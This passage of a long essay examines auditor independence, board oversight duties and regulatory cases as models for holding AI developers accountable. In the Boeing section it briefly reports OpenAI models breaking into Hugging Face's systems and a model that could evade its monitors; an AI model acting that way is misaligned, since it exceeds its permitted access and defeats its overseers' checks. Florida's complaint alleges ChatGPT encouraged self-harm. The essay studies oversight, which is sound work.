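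Andersen had access to the records, and its staff had recognised many of the risks. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, told the board's audit committee in February 1999 that many of the company's accounting practices "push limits", according to his notes and a colleague's account. Andersen's internal reviews put Enron in the "Maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. Fourteen senior partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep the client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and decided to keep Enron. Fox News (2015) reported that they also estimated Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

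There had been earlier signs. According to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*, Andersen suggested corrections to Enron's books in 1997 that came to nearly half of that year's net income, but they were treated as "immaterial".

At a Senate subcommittee hearing, a senator asked Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired Enron's audit committee for more than ten years, if he had ever known auditors to say that they were too close to management. He said he had not, and added, "They would not last very long if they did that." He and his fellow directors said that they had reasonably relied on Enron's auditor, Andersen. The subcommittee rejected this defence because directors have their own duty of oversight.

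Enron's 59,000 stockholders lost almost everything, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, and 28,000 people at Andersen lost their jobs. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm gave up its licences to audit. The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts that the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, too late to save the business. The prospect of ruin had not made the partners drop a client they knew to be risky, perhaps because they thought ruin unlikely. The threat may also be less believable today, because only four large audit firms remain and a regulator that closed one would leave big companies with very few auditors to choose from.

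Sarbanes-Oxley addressed several of these failings. It stopped auditors from selling bookkeeping and many other services to the companies they audit. It moved the hiring of the auditor from the managers whose figures the auditor checks to a committee of independent directors, which also had to set up a channel for anonymous complaints from employees. But the company being audited still chose and paid the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, and Congress declined, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) recall in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their study tested what happens when the audited party no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

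### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside environmental audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Researchers inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

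Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for 233 plants, chosen at random from 473 around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 stayed under the usual rules as a control group. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
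| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings actually within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within it | 29% | 5% |

Engineering colleges did the repeat checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year the researchers scored each auditor on the gap between the two sets of readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of the study the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants, which let the researchers see what auditors were doing under the usual rules.

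Those auditors had been reporting pollution just low enough to pass. For airborne particles, they put 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit. The colleges found 19% of readings in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

The table also shows how much an investor, a regulator or anyone else could learn from an audit, if we assume that auditors' errors all favoured the plants. Under the usual arrangement, 56 of every 85 readings that auditors reported as within the limit really were, or 66%. Someone who had not seen an audit and guessed that every reading complied would have been right 56% of the time. With the reform, 62 of every 67 such reports were true, or about 92%.

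Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both the old and the reformed arrangements at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random, which suggests that the reform did not work only by attracting more honest auditors. In Gujarat, at least, changing auditors' incentives was enough to change what they reported. This bears on an older argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

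The treatment plants also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

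The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters. This is probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed little for a plant slightly over the limit.

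Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every treated plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Random assignment on its own might have achieved little if the fee had still been too low to pay for measurements, and repeat checks would have deterred auditors less if they had still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, with or without the reform. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

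The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

Studies of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, suggest a similar bias in financial markets, although there has been no equivalent experiment there. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Another study found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

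### What inspections say about the value of audits

PCAOB inspections are a US counterpart to Gujarat's repeat checks, though the inspectors review the auditor's work rather than redo the accounts. More than two decades after Enron, the PCAOB still reported Part I.A deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In its 2025 inspections, it found fault with 66% of brokerage-firm audits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

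These figures are a serious reason not to take an audit opinion at face value, but they do not show that the accounts were wrong. In its report on Deloitte, one of the four largest firms, the PCAOB (2026) cautioned that a deficiency in an audit does not necessarily mean that the company misstated its finances. An auditor can fail to gather enough evidence for figures that happen to be correct. The Center for Audit Quality, which has an interest in the matter because it represents auditors, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a full assessment of a firm.

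Organisations uncover fraud through tips more often than through any other method, including audits, which raises a separate doubt about the value of audits. This would be a reason to do more to protect people who report wrongdoing. It does not settle what audits are worth, because expecting an audit may deter managers from cheating, and nobody can count the frauds that never happened. Researchers also cannot easily compare audited with unaudited companies on US stock exchanges, where audits are compulsory.

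Recent inspection results also raise the question of who checks the inspectors. The deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The two next-largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, according to Flook (2026) in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. One of its executives told CFO Dive that the firm had considered its earlier rate unacceptable and had been "very focused on improvements".

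A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), doubts that better auditing fully explains the fall in the rate from 20% to 8%. Extending the trend since 2022 would have given a rate of about 17%. The post puts the odds of the fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, so the audits, the way inspectors chose or judged them, or the regulator's attitude must have changed. In the same period, the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members.

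The timing of the reports also looked odd. The board dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but the 2026 dates spanned nine weeks. Audit firms see a draft and have 30 days to object, and the board can then remove findings. The post suggests, as speculation, that this may have happened. The law keeps the drafts and objections confidential, so the public cannot find out. Audit committees can ask their own auditors what changed between the draft and final report, and Congress could probably demand the documents.

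### What could carry over to AI

AI developers mostly choose the outsiders who test their models and agree terms with them privately, much as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. In their 2026 paper on AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. A common fund for audits, raised by a levy on AI developers, would have a partial precedent in the fees on public companies that fund the PCAOB.

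Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing fairly standard work. Few organisations can assess a leading AI developer, and each would need time to learn how its systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must spend heavily to get to know a client, as in finance. A regulator could do the same for AI developers, although a longer assignment gives an auditor more time to grow close to the company.

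Repeat checks depend on agreement about what to measure, which AI largely lacks. A pollution limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre means the same thing to an auditor and to an engineering college. They use the same methods, so a large and persistent gap between their readings suggests that someone has been careless or dishonest. The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 was not evidence of either, because the two had not run the same test.

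For some claims, the missing standard would not be hard to write. Suppose a developer's auditor reports that a model refuses 91.5% of dangerous requests, and a second evaluator repeats the test. If each draws 1,000 requests at random from the same pool and uses the same model, settings and rules for what counts as a refusal, their results would differ by more than about 2.5 percentage points only one time in 20 by chance. A second result of 80% would then need an explanation. If the second evaluator writes its own requests, 80% might only mean that they were harder. For a product already on sale, the second evaluator could also run the test unannounced through an ordinary customer account, as the engineering colleges did when they visited the plants without warning.

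No such pool exists for broad judgements, such as whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Accounting has the same weakness where business practices change faster than the rules. Enron's corporate secretary noted at a 2001 audit committee meeting that accounting rules had "not kept up" with the company's practices and that "some interpretation is necessary", which Enron's management and its well-paid auditor provided. AI developers often write their own safety thresholds, so an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own document could approve a very lax one. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures and criteria. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The dispute over the Big Four's results suggests that such a body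 would need protection from political pressure, and that outsiders would need some way to see whether its findings had changed before publication.

Securities law is harder to transfer to AI than auditing. Section 11 applies to a document that the company must file, with contents set by law and named people answerable for it, and courts can measure the loss by the fall in the security's price. A safety statement in a developer's blog post usually has no personal signatory, and there is no share price to measure the loss of someone harmed by a model. Without legal consequences, even an accurate audit may change little. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the plants that reduced their pollution were mainly those with reason to fear this.

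## Boeing: directors' liability for failing to watch over safety

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor led flight control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. OPB (2021) reported that retirement funds for New York state employees and for Colorado firefighters and police, which owned Boeing shares, brought a derivative suit, meaning they sued the directors on the company's behalf. They argued that the board had made no serious effort to oversee the safety of its aircraft. A Boeing director had told journalists otherwise, so the suit also tested the company's public account of how it handled safety.

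### The duty of oversight

Boeing is a Delaware corporation, as are most large US companies, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties. The duty of oversight is called the Caremark duty, after Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over accusations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders blamed the directors. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law.

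Directors can breach this duty by setting up no reporting system at all, or by having one and consciously failing to use it, for instance by ignoring warnings. In both cases, shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness (Matera, 2026, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

For two decades, very few of these claims survived a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before any evidence is heard. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more likely to survive. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed its factories for months and needed rescue financing. According to Mondaq, shareholders alleged that increasingly serious food safety problems had come to light beforehand and that there was no record of the board ever discussing them.

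Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because directors must try to keep themselves informed about a compliance issue that is "intrinsically critical" to the business (quoted in JD Supra). Food safety is such an issue for a company that sells only ice cream.

### The records and the public statements

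A derivative claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone. To bring the claim without the board's approval, shareholders must set out specific facts showing that the board could not decide fairly, usually because most of its members face a real risk of liability. They must do this before discovery, when they cannot yet make the company hand over evidence.

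Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder inspect company books and records for a proper purpose, which includes investigating wrongdoing if there is some credible sign of it. Courts had gradually extended this right from board minutes to emails and texts, as Cooley (2025) recounts. Boeing gave the shareholders more than 44,000 documents, totaling about 630,000 pages. With so many records produced, a judge could reasonably infer that the board had not discussed safety if the documents did not mention such a discussion.

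In May 2019 David Calhoun, then the board's lead independent director and later Boeing's chief executive, gave a series of interviews defending the board. The shareholders compared his account with the documents.

| What Calhoun told journalists | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| The whole board heard about the first crash immediately and met very quickly. | The directors first discussed it together on an optional call 25 days later. |
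| The board took part in evaluating the safety of the 737 MAX. | No board committee had the job of overseeing aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. |
| The board considered grounding the plane after the first crash. | The records contained no such discussion. |

On 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, let the claim against the directors go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the shareholders' factual allegations are true, so she decided only that they had described a breach of duty, without finding that the directors had committed one.

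Her first ground was the lack of a reporting system. Managers had no standing instruction to tell the board about safety, and their reports mostly covered production and costs. Boeing had no process for passing employees' safety complaints to the directors. The company argued that it had complied with the federal aviation regulator's requirements, but Zurn held that a product's apparent compliance with regulations does not satisfy the board's own duty.

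She also treated the first crash as a warning the board ignored. The directors had handled it largely as a public relations problem, and in February 2019, a month before the second crash, they put off an internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs.

The remaining question was whether the directors had acted in bad faith, and Calhoun's inaccurate reassurance in press interviews became evidence that they had. If he was describing what a responsible board would have done, the directors probably knew that they should have been doing it.

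### A settlement that cost the directors nothing

The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million, which the investor adviser ISS called one of the largest derivative settlements on record. The directors' insurers paid the full amount, which went to Boeing after deducting up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing, according to Carrier Management (2021). Boeing therefore recovered at least $207.8 million, about 8% of the $2.5 billion it had agreed to pay that January to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the aviation regulator about MCAS. The crash victims' families received none of the settlement because the legal claim belonged to Boeing.

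Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, keep the chief executive and chair posts separate, publish a yearly report on safety improvements, and run an ombudsperson programme for at least five years to hear employees' concerns. The ombudsperson reports to Boeing's own chief aerospace safety officer, as Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* notes, and so is not an outside check.

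### Why these claims usually fail

The main obstacle is the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company, and they do not ask whether it was wise. Delaware also lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do so. That protection does not cover bad faith, so shareholders need to prove bad faith, which depends on what the directors knew. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, quotes a court's summary of the test: "directors must know that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations".

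Insurance weakens the threat further. A director who expects an insurer to pay risks mainly embarrassment and lost time. Policies usually stop covering deliberate misconduct once a court has made a final finding of it, which gives directors a reason to settle before judgment. Shareholders also have a reason to settle, because if they prove deliberate misconduct at trial, they could lose the insurers' money.

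As a result, courts rarely reach a verdict. Directors and officers of Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a $7 billion oversight claim about user data in July 2025, one day into the trial. By then, no shareholder had won at trial on a claim of total failure of oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025). The Blue Bell case became the first to complete a trial, in March 2026, more than a decade after the listeria outbreak. The company's former chief executive testified that its leaders regularly reviewed food safety inspections. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors would probably win, although the testimony had raised doubts in court about how warnings reached them.

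A second Boeing case shows how much the outcome can depend on a board's records. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued the directors again, and in 2026 Zurn dismissed the suit. By then the board had an Aerospace Safety Committee and, as Zurn wrote, had "received copious reporting on numerous manufacturing and compliance risks" (quoted in Skadden, 2026). In 95 pages of their complaint, the shareholders recited three years of these reports and presented them as warnings that the directors had ignored. Zurn replied that this theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Some of the supposed warnings were unrelated to door plugs, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

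The same judge had let one suit proceed when the records contained little about safety and dismissed another when they contained a great deal. The difference is justified, because if every report of a problem could later count as an ignored warning, boards would have a reason to ask for fewer reports. But the 2026 ruling is little evidence of whether Boeing built its aircraft well. Courts can use the duty of oversight to test a statement such as "our board reviews safety closely", but not to establish that a product is safe.

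### Records kept with a lawsuit in mind

In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) studied every Delaware oversight case since 1996 and found that the doctrine had changed what boards do, even though courts seldom impose liability under it. Record-keeping is one example. Within two weeks of the first Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal reminded directors to document their safety oversight in a form they could later give to shareholders (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021).

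This is useful to outsiders because dated minutes are hard to revise after an accident. But minutes that lawyers prepare with a future judge in mind may leave out the most revealing parts of a discussion. Emails are less guarded, and they have been harder to get since 2025.

In March 2025 Delaware amended Section 220 to define "books and records" as a fixed list that includes board minutes, materials given to directors for their meetings, and annual financial statements. To obtain anything else, such as emails, a shareholder must now show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it is needed. Previously, the shareholder only had to show that the need was more likely than not (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025). A company may also insist that everything it hands over counts as part of any later complaint (Goodwin, 2025), so that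 a judge can read the documents that help the directors as well as those the shareholders quote.

Companies had complained that requests for emails and texts were leading to months of litigation, and Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) calls the amendment "a much-needed modern overhaul". Courts applying the old law already granted access to emails only as an exception, so the change is smaller than it may look. In a December 2025 case under that law, summarised by Morris James (2026), a magistrate allowed inspection of formal board documents only. The amendment also gives companies a new reason to keep minutes, since a court can order a company that has none to produce substitutes.

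Still, access is narrower, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment in February 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*). Under the current rules, the Boeing shareholders could probably still have shown that no committee oversaw safety and that the minutes hardly mentioned it. But they would have had more trouble getting the details they needed to contradict Calhoun, such as the chief executive's emails to directors or proof of when an optional call took place.

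### What a developer's board would have to do

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Applying the duty to an AI developer therefore requires reasoning by analogy. Courts have given no clear test for which risks are "mission-critical", according to Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, but for a company that sells little except AI models, the models' behaviour is a strong candidate.

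If so, *Marchand* implies that a standing rule would have to require managers to tell the board when a model has crossed a danger threshold. The first Boeing ruling suggests that a board committee should be responsible for model safety and set aside regular time to discuss it, and that employees should have a way to get warnings to the committee. After a serious incident, such as the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, directors would need to find out what had happened, decide on a response, though not necessarily the safest one, and record it.

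Matera considers companies that use AI to watch for misconduct and other risks. He argues that AI does not change the legal standard, but does change how directors prove good faith. Directors need not understand how a model works internally, but they should know what it does in the company's monitoring, have someone validate it, and review it periodically. If the system misses a danger, the directors have not ignored a warning, because they never received one. But they may be liable if they learn that the system is failing and keep relying on it. Warnings of such a failure could include an unexplained drop in alerts or a whistleblower's complaint about something the system should have caught.

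This applies especially to developers, which use AI to monitor their own models. On Matera's reasoning, if a board learned that a model could sometimes evade its monitors, as OpenAI found with Astra, and asked nothing further, it would be more exposed to liability than a board that had never heard of the problem. Directors can also be liable for having no reporting system, a rule that is supposed to stop them from protecting themselves by staying ignorant.

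Some lawyers would apply the duty much more widely. A guest post on The D&O Diary (2026) argues that directors owe it whenever their company deploys AI, which would cover a developer's business customers too. Shiman's findings are a reason to discount such warnings, many of which come from firms that sell advice to boards.

The duty may also fit AI developers poorly. It mainly concerns obeying the law, and aircraft and food are heavily regulated, whereas AI rules are more fragmented. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke any law. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that the shareholders in the second Boeing case had not alleged that the production targets were illegal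 either. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, by the law firm Akin, contrasts AI rules with securities regulation, which gives directors a baseline they can meet. Laws that bind developers to their own safety commitments would provide part of such a baseline.

In *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* (2026), the Court of Chancery said that oversight duties concern compliance inside the company and do not extend to detecting misconduct by third parties, according to Sultanian (2026) in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*. An AI developer's directors could make the same argument if a criminal used its model. Shareholders could answer that the failed safeguards were part of the company's own product. The Boeing rulings give that answer some support, but no court has tested it.

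Even a strong claim reaches court only if a shareholder wants to bring it. Anthropic, a Delaware company, priced its first public share offering in November 2026, according to a *Financial Times* headline listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, so ordinary investors will be able to ask for its board minutes. But they would be suing over losses to the company, and a model can do great harm to other people without causing the company a loss. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must also weigh its stated purpose, but that is a separate duty. Meta's value had risen to nearly $2 trillion when its directors went to trial, and The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025) noted that directors can defend pushing the limits of the law as serving shareholders. The law professor Ann Lipton told the newspaper that people increasingly turn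 to corporate and securities law because they think other regulators are not doing their job.

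## Advertising, investor and safety claims about AI that regulators took to court

Regulators can act against a company for a false statement without owning its shares or having lost anything by believing it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising, the SEC polices what companies tell investors, and each state's attorney general enforces that state's consumer protection law. By the end of November 2026, the FTC, the SEC and at least ten states had brought cases over claims about AI. The cases that have ended involved small companies and simple claims. The states' suits against OpenAI, which test broader claims about safety, are still at an early stage.

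### Workado's accuracy claim

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold AI Content Detector, a tool for telling whether a person or an AI program had written a text. The company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to a Federal Register notice (2025). In October 2023 its website said the tool had learned from "online blogs, wikipedia, essays, and more", as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025).

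In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found Workado's tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The model behind it was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. CyberScoop reported that Workado had taken the model from Hugging Face and had not built or trained it. The company had never tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text that customers usually submitted.

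Suppose a customer thinks it equally likely that a person or an AI program wrote a text, and that the detector is equally accurate on both. If the advertisement were true, a verdict of "AI" would raise the customer's confidence that an AI program wrote it from 50% to 98%. At the tested accuracy, it would rise only to 53%, so the customer would have paid for a tool barely better than guessing. Anyone could have found this out without inside access by giving the tool texts whose authors they already knew.

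The FTC brought the case under section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency has long read that ban to require advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a rule known as substantiation. In an ordinary lawsuit, a claimant who disputes the 98% figure must show that it is wrong. Under the substantiation rule, the FTC can win by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, even if the claim turns out to be true. The FTC still bears the formal burden of proof in a contested case, but a company without suitable test results has little evidence to offer in its defense.

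The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. The FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that states a figure such as 98% also implies that somebody measured it on the kind of text the advertisement mentions, so results on scholarly abstracts could not support a claim about other kinds of text.

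Workado settled with the FTC, and the order became final on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. It bars the company from advertising the detector's accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence". Workado also had to retract its claims and notify customers. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an order or a specific rule. The case therefore stopped a false claim but does little to deter other companies from making one.

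### Delphia, Global Predictions and Nate

On 18 March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said from 2019 to 2023 that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would do well. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found that neither used AI in the way it had described. O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* describes these as the first enforcement actions over "AI washing", a term that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, had used for false or exaggerated claims about AI.

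Clients could not easily have discovered that Delphia's claims were false, since a portfolio looks much the same whether software or a person chose the shares. The SEC could, because it can examine the records of advisers registered with it. According to its order, Delphia told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used client data in this way and had no algorithm for doing so. Delphia then corrected some statements but kept making similar ones until 2023.

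Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024). Penalties this size deter only small frauds. If a company expects a 20% chance of exposure, a $225,000 penalty has an expected value of $45,000, so it outweighs the profit from a false claim only if that profit is smaller. Lost customers would raise this threshold, but outsiders can't easily estimate by how much.

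Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings. Four days after the announcement, Delphia's chief executive, Andrew Peek, told customers on the chat platform Discord that the SEC's press release was "more of a marketing stunt", as The Logic reported. He later said he had not meant to imply that the allegations were untrue. SEC settlements at the time barred companies from publicly denying the allegations. Delphia and Workado did not contest the official accounts of what their software could do, but no judge has weighed the evidence on both sides. A settlement is weaker evidence of guilt than a verdict, because it saves the regulator years of work and may cost a company with small revenues less than a defence.

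The case over Nate, a shopping app, involved much more money and a possible prison sentence. The app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with one tap. Its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, told investors that it worked "like magic" using AI. On 9 April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York filed parallel actions against him. Leiva (2025), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describes these as the first AI-washing cases that the SEC and the Justice Department brought under the Trump administration. The authorities allege a fraud that ran from 2019 to December 2022, according to DLA Piper (2025).

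Prosecutors say that workers in the Philippines and Romania were filling in the orders (Morris, 2025). They say the software completed effectively none by itself, and allege that Saniger raised more than $42 million by claiming otherwise. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors must prove these allegations beyond reasonable doubt.

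Nate's customers could not have caught this, because the parcel arrived either way. Professional investors apparently did not catch it either, although they could have asked to see the system at work before investing. The news site The Information reported on the app's heavy reliance on human labour in 2022, three years before the charges. Any user could measure the result Workado claimed, but checking how Nate produced its results takes company records or insiders. The same is true of many statements about AI safety, such as a developer's claim that it tests its models in a sealed environment.

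These cases also took a long time. The FTC's final order came 22 months after the website claims it challenged, and the charges over Nate came about six years after the alleged fraud began. AI developers may replace a model several times in that time, so an order about one model's safety could come after customers have stopped using it.

### Which developers now answer to shareholders

Nate never sold shares to the public, so the fraud charges show that securities law can apply to private companies too. But a public offering adds stricter liability for errors in the registration statement, and many more people could sue over the company's later statements.

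Several leading developers have now gone public. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Google's parent company and Meta were already public. OpenAI filed for an offering in June (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026).

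Securities law encourages these companies to describe dangers as well as successes, because investors can also sue over misleading omissions. On 10 November, Anthropic warned in an amended registration statement that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. A company runs a much greater legal risk by leaving out a danger than by including it, so lawyers at even a very careful developer might well have recommended the same warning. The warning shows that Anthropic thinks the danger is worth mentioning, but not how likely it is or how good the company's safeguards are.

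Securities law does not compensate people whom a model has harmed, and state attorneys general are using consumer protection law on their behalf.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither. The statements it objects to range from very general to fairly specific.

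| What OpenAI or Altman conveyed | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission". | OpenAI undermined safety in the pursuit of profit and did not test ChatGPT adequately. |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. | The free version does not check ages, and parents get alerts only in limited situations, after linking accounts. |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". | ChatGPT often gives false information, and the advertisements do not mention this. |
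| ChatGPT can help people manage their health. | People who used AI chatbots to diagnose an illness did no better than people without them. |

Florida also argues that ChatGPT's use of the word "I" and emotional language falsely presents the product as having human characteristics.

To prove deception under Florida's law, the state must show that a statement, omission or practice was "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. It does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive. To get a civil penalty, it must show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. That is easier to prove than the knowledge or recklessness required for a securities fraud claim.

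The evidence so far comes from outside the company. Florida says it has personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning it believes the facts are true and expects to prove them later. It relies on news reports, other people's lawsuits and published research. Florida cites a study by broadcasters that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news, but the study covered several companies' products, so the figure is not ChatGPT's own error rate. Researchers who posed as 13-year-olds came closer to testing the claim about teenagers. According to the state, ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed advice on drug use, extreme diets or self-harm.

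The most serious allegations involve deaths. Florida says that ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, to kill himself, and that it answered questions from a gunman shortly before he killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. A separate criminal investigation into OpenAI began after prosecutors read the gunman's chat logs and was still open in June, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. These events explain much of the public anger, but they do not by themselves prove deception, because a product can cause terrible harm without its maker having lied about it. For this reason, the state has also sued for negligence and public nuisance.

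The maximum civil penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of a thousand deceptive advertisements, OpenAI would owe at most $10 million. If it counted one for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion, or a little over 1% of the $850 billion at which Florida says investors value the company.

### Eight more states, and OpenAI's reply

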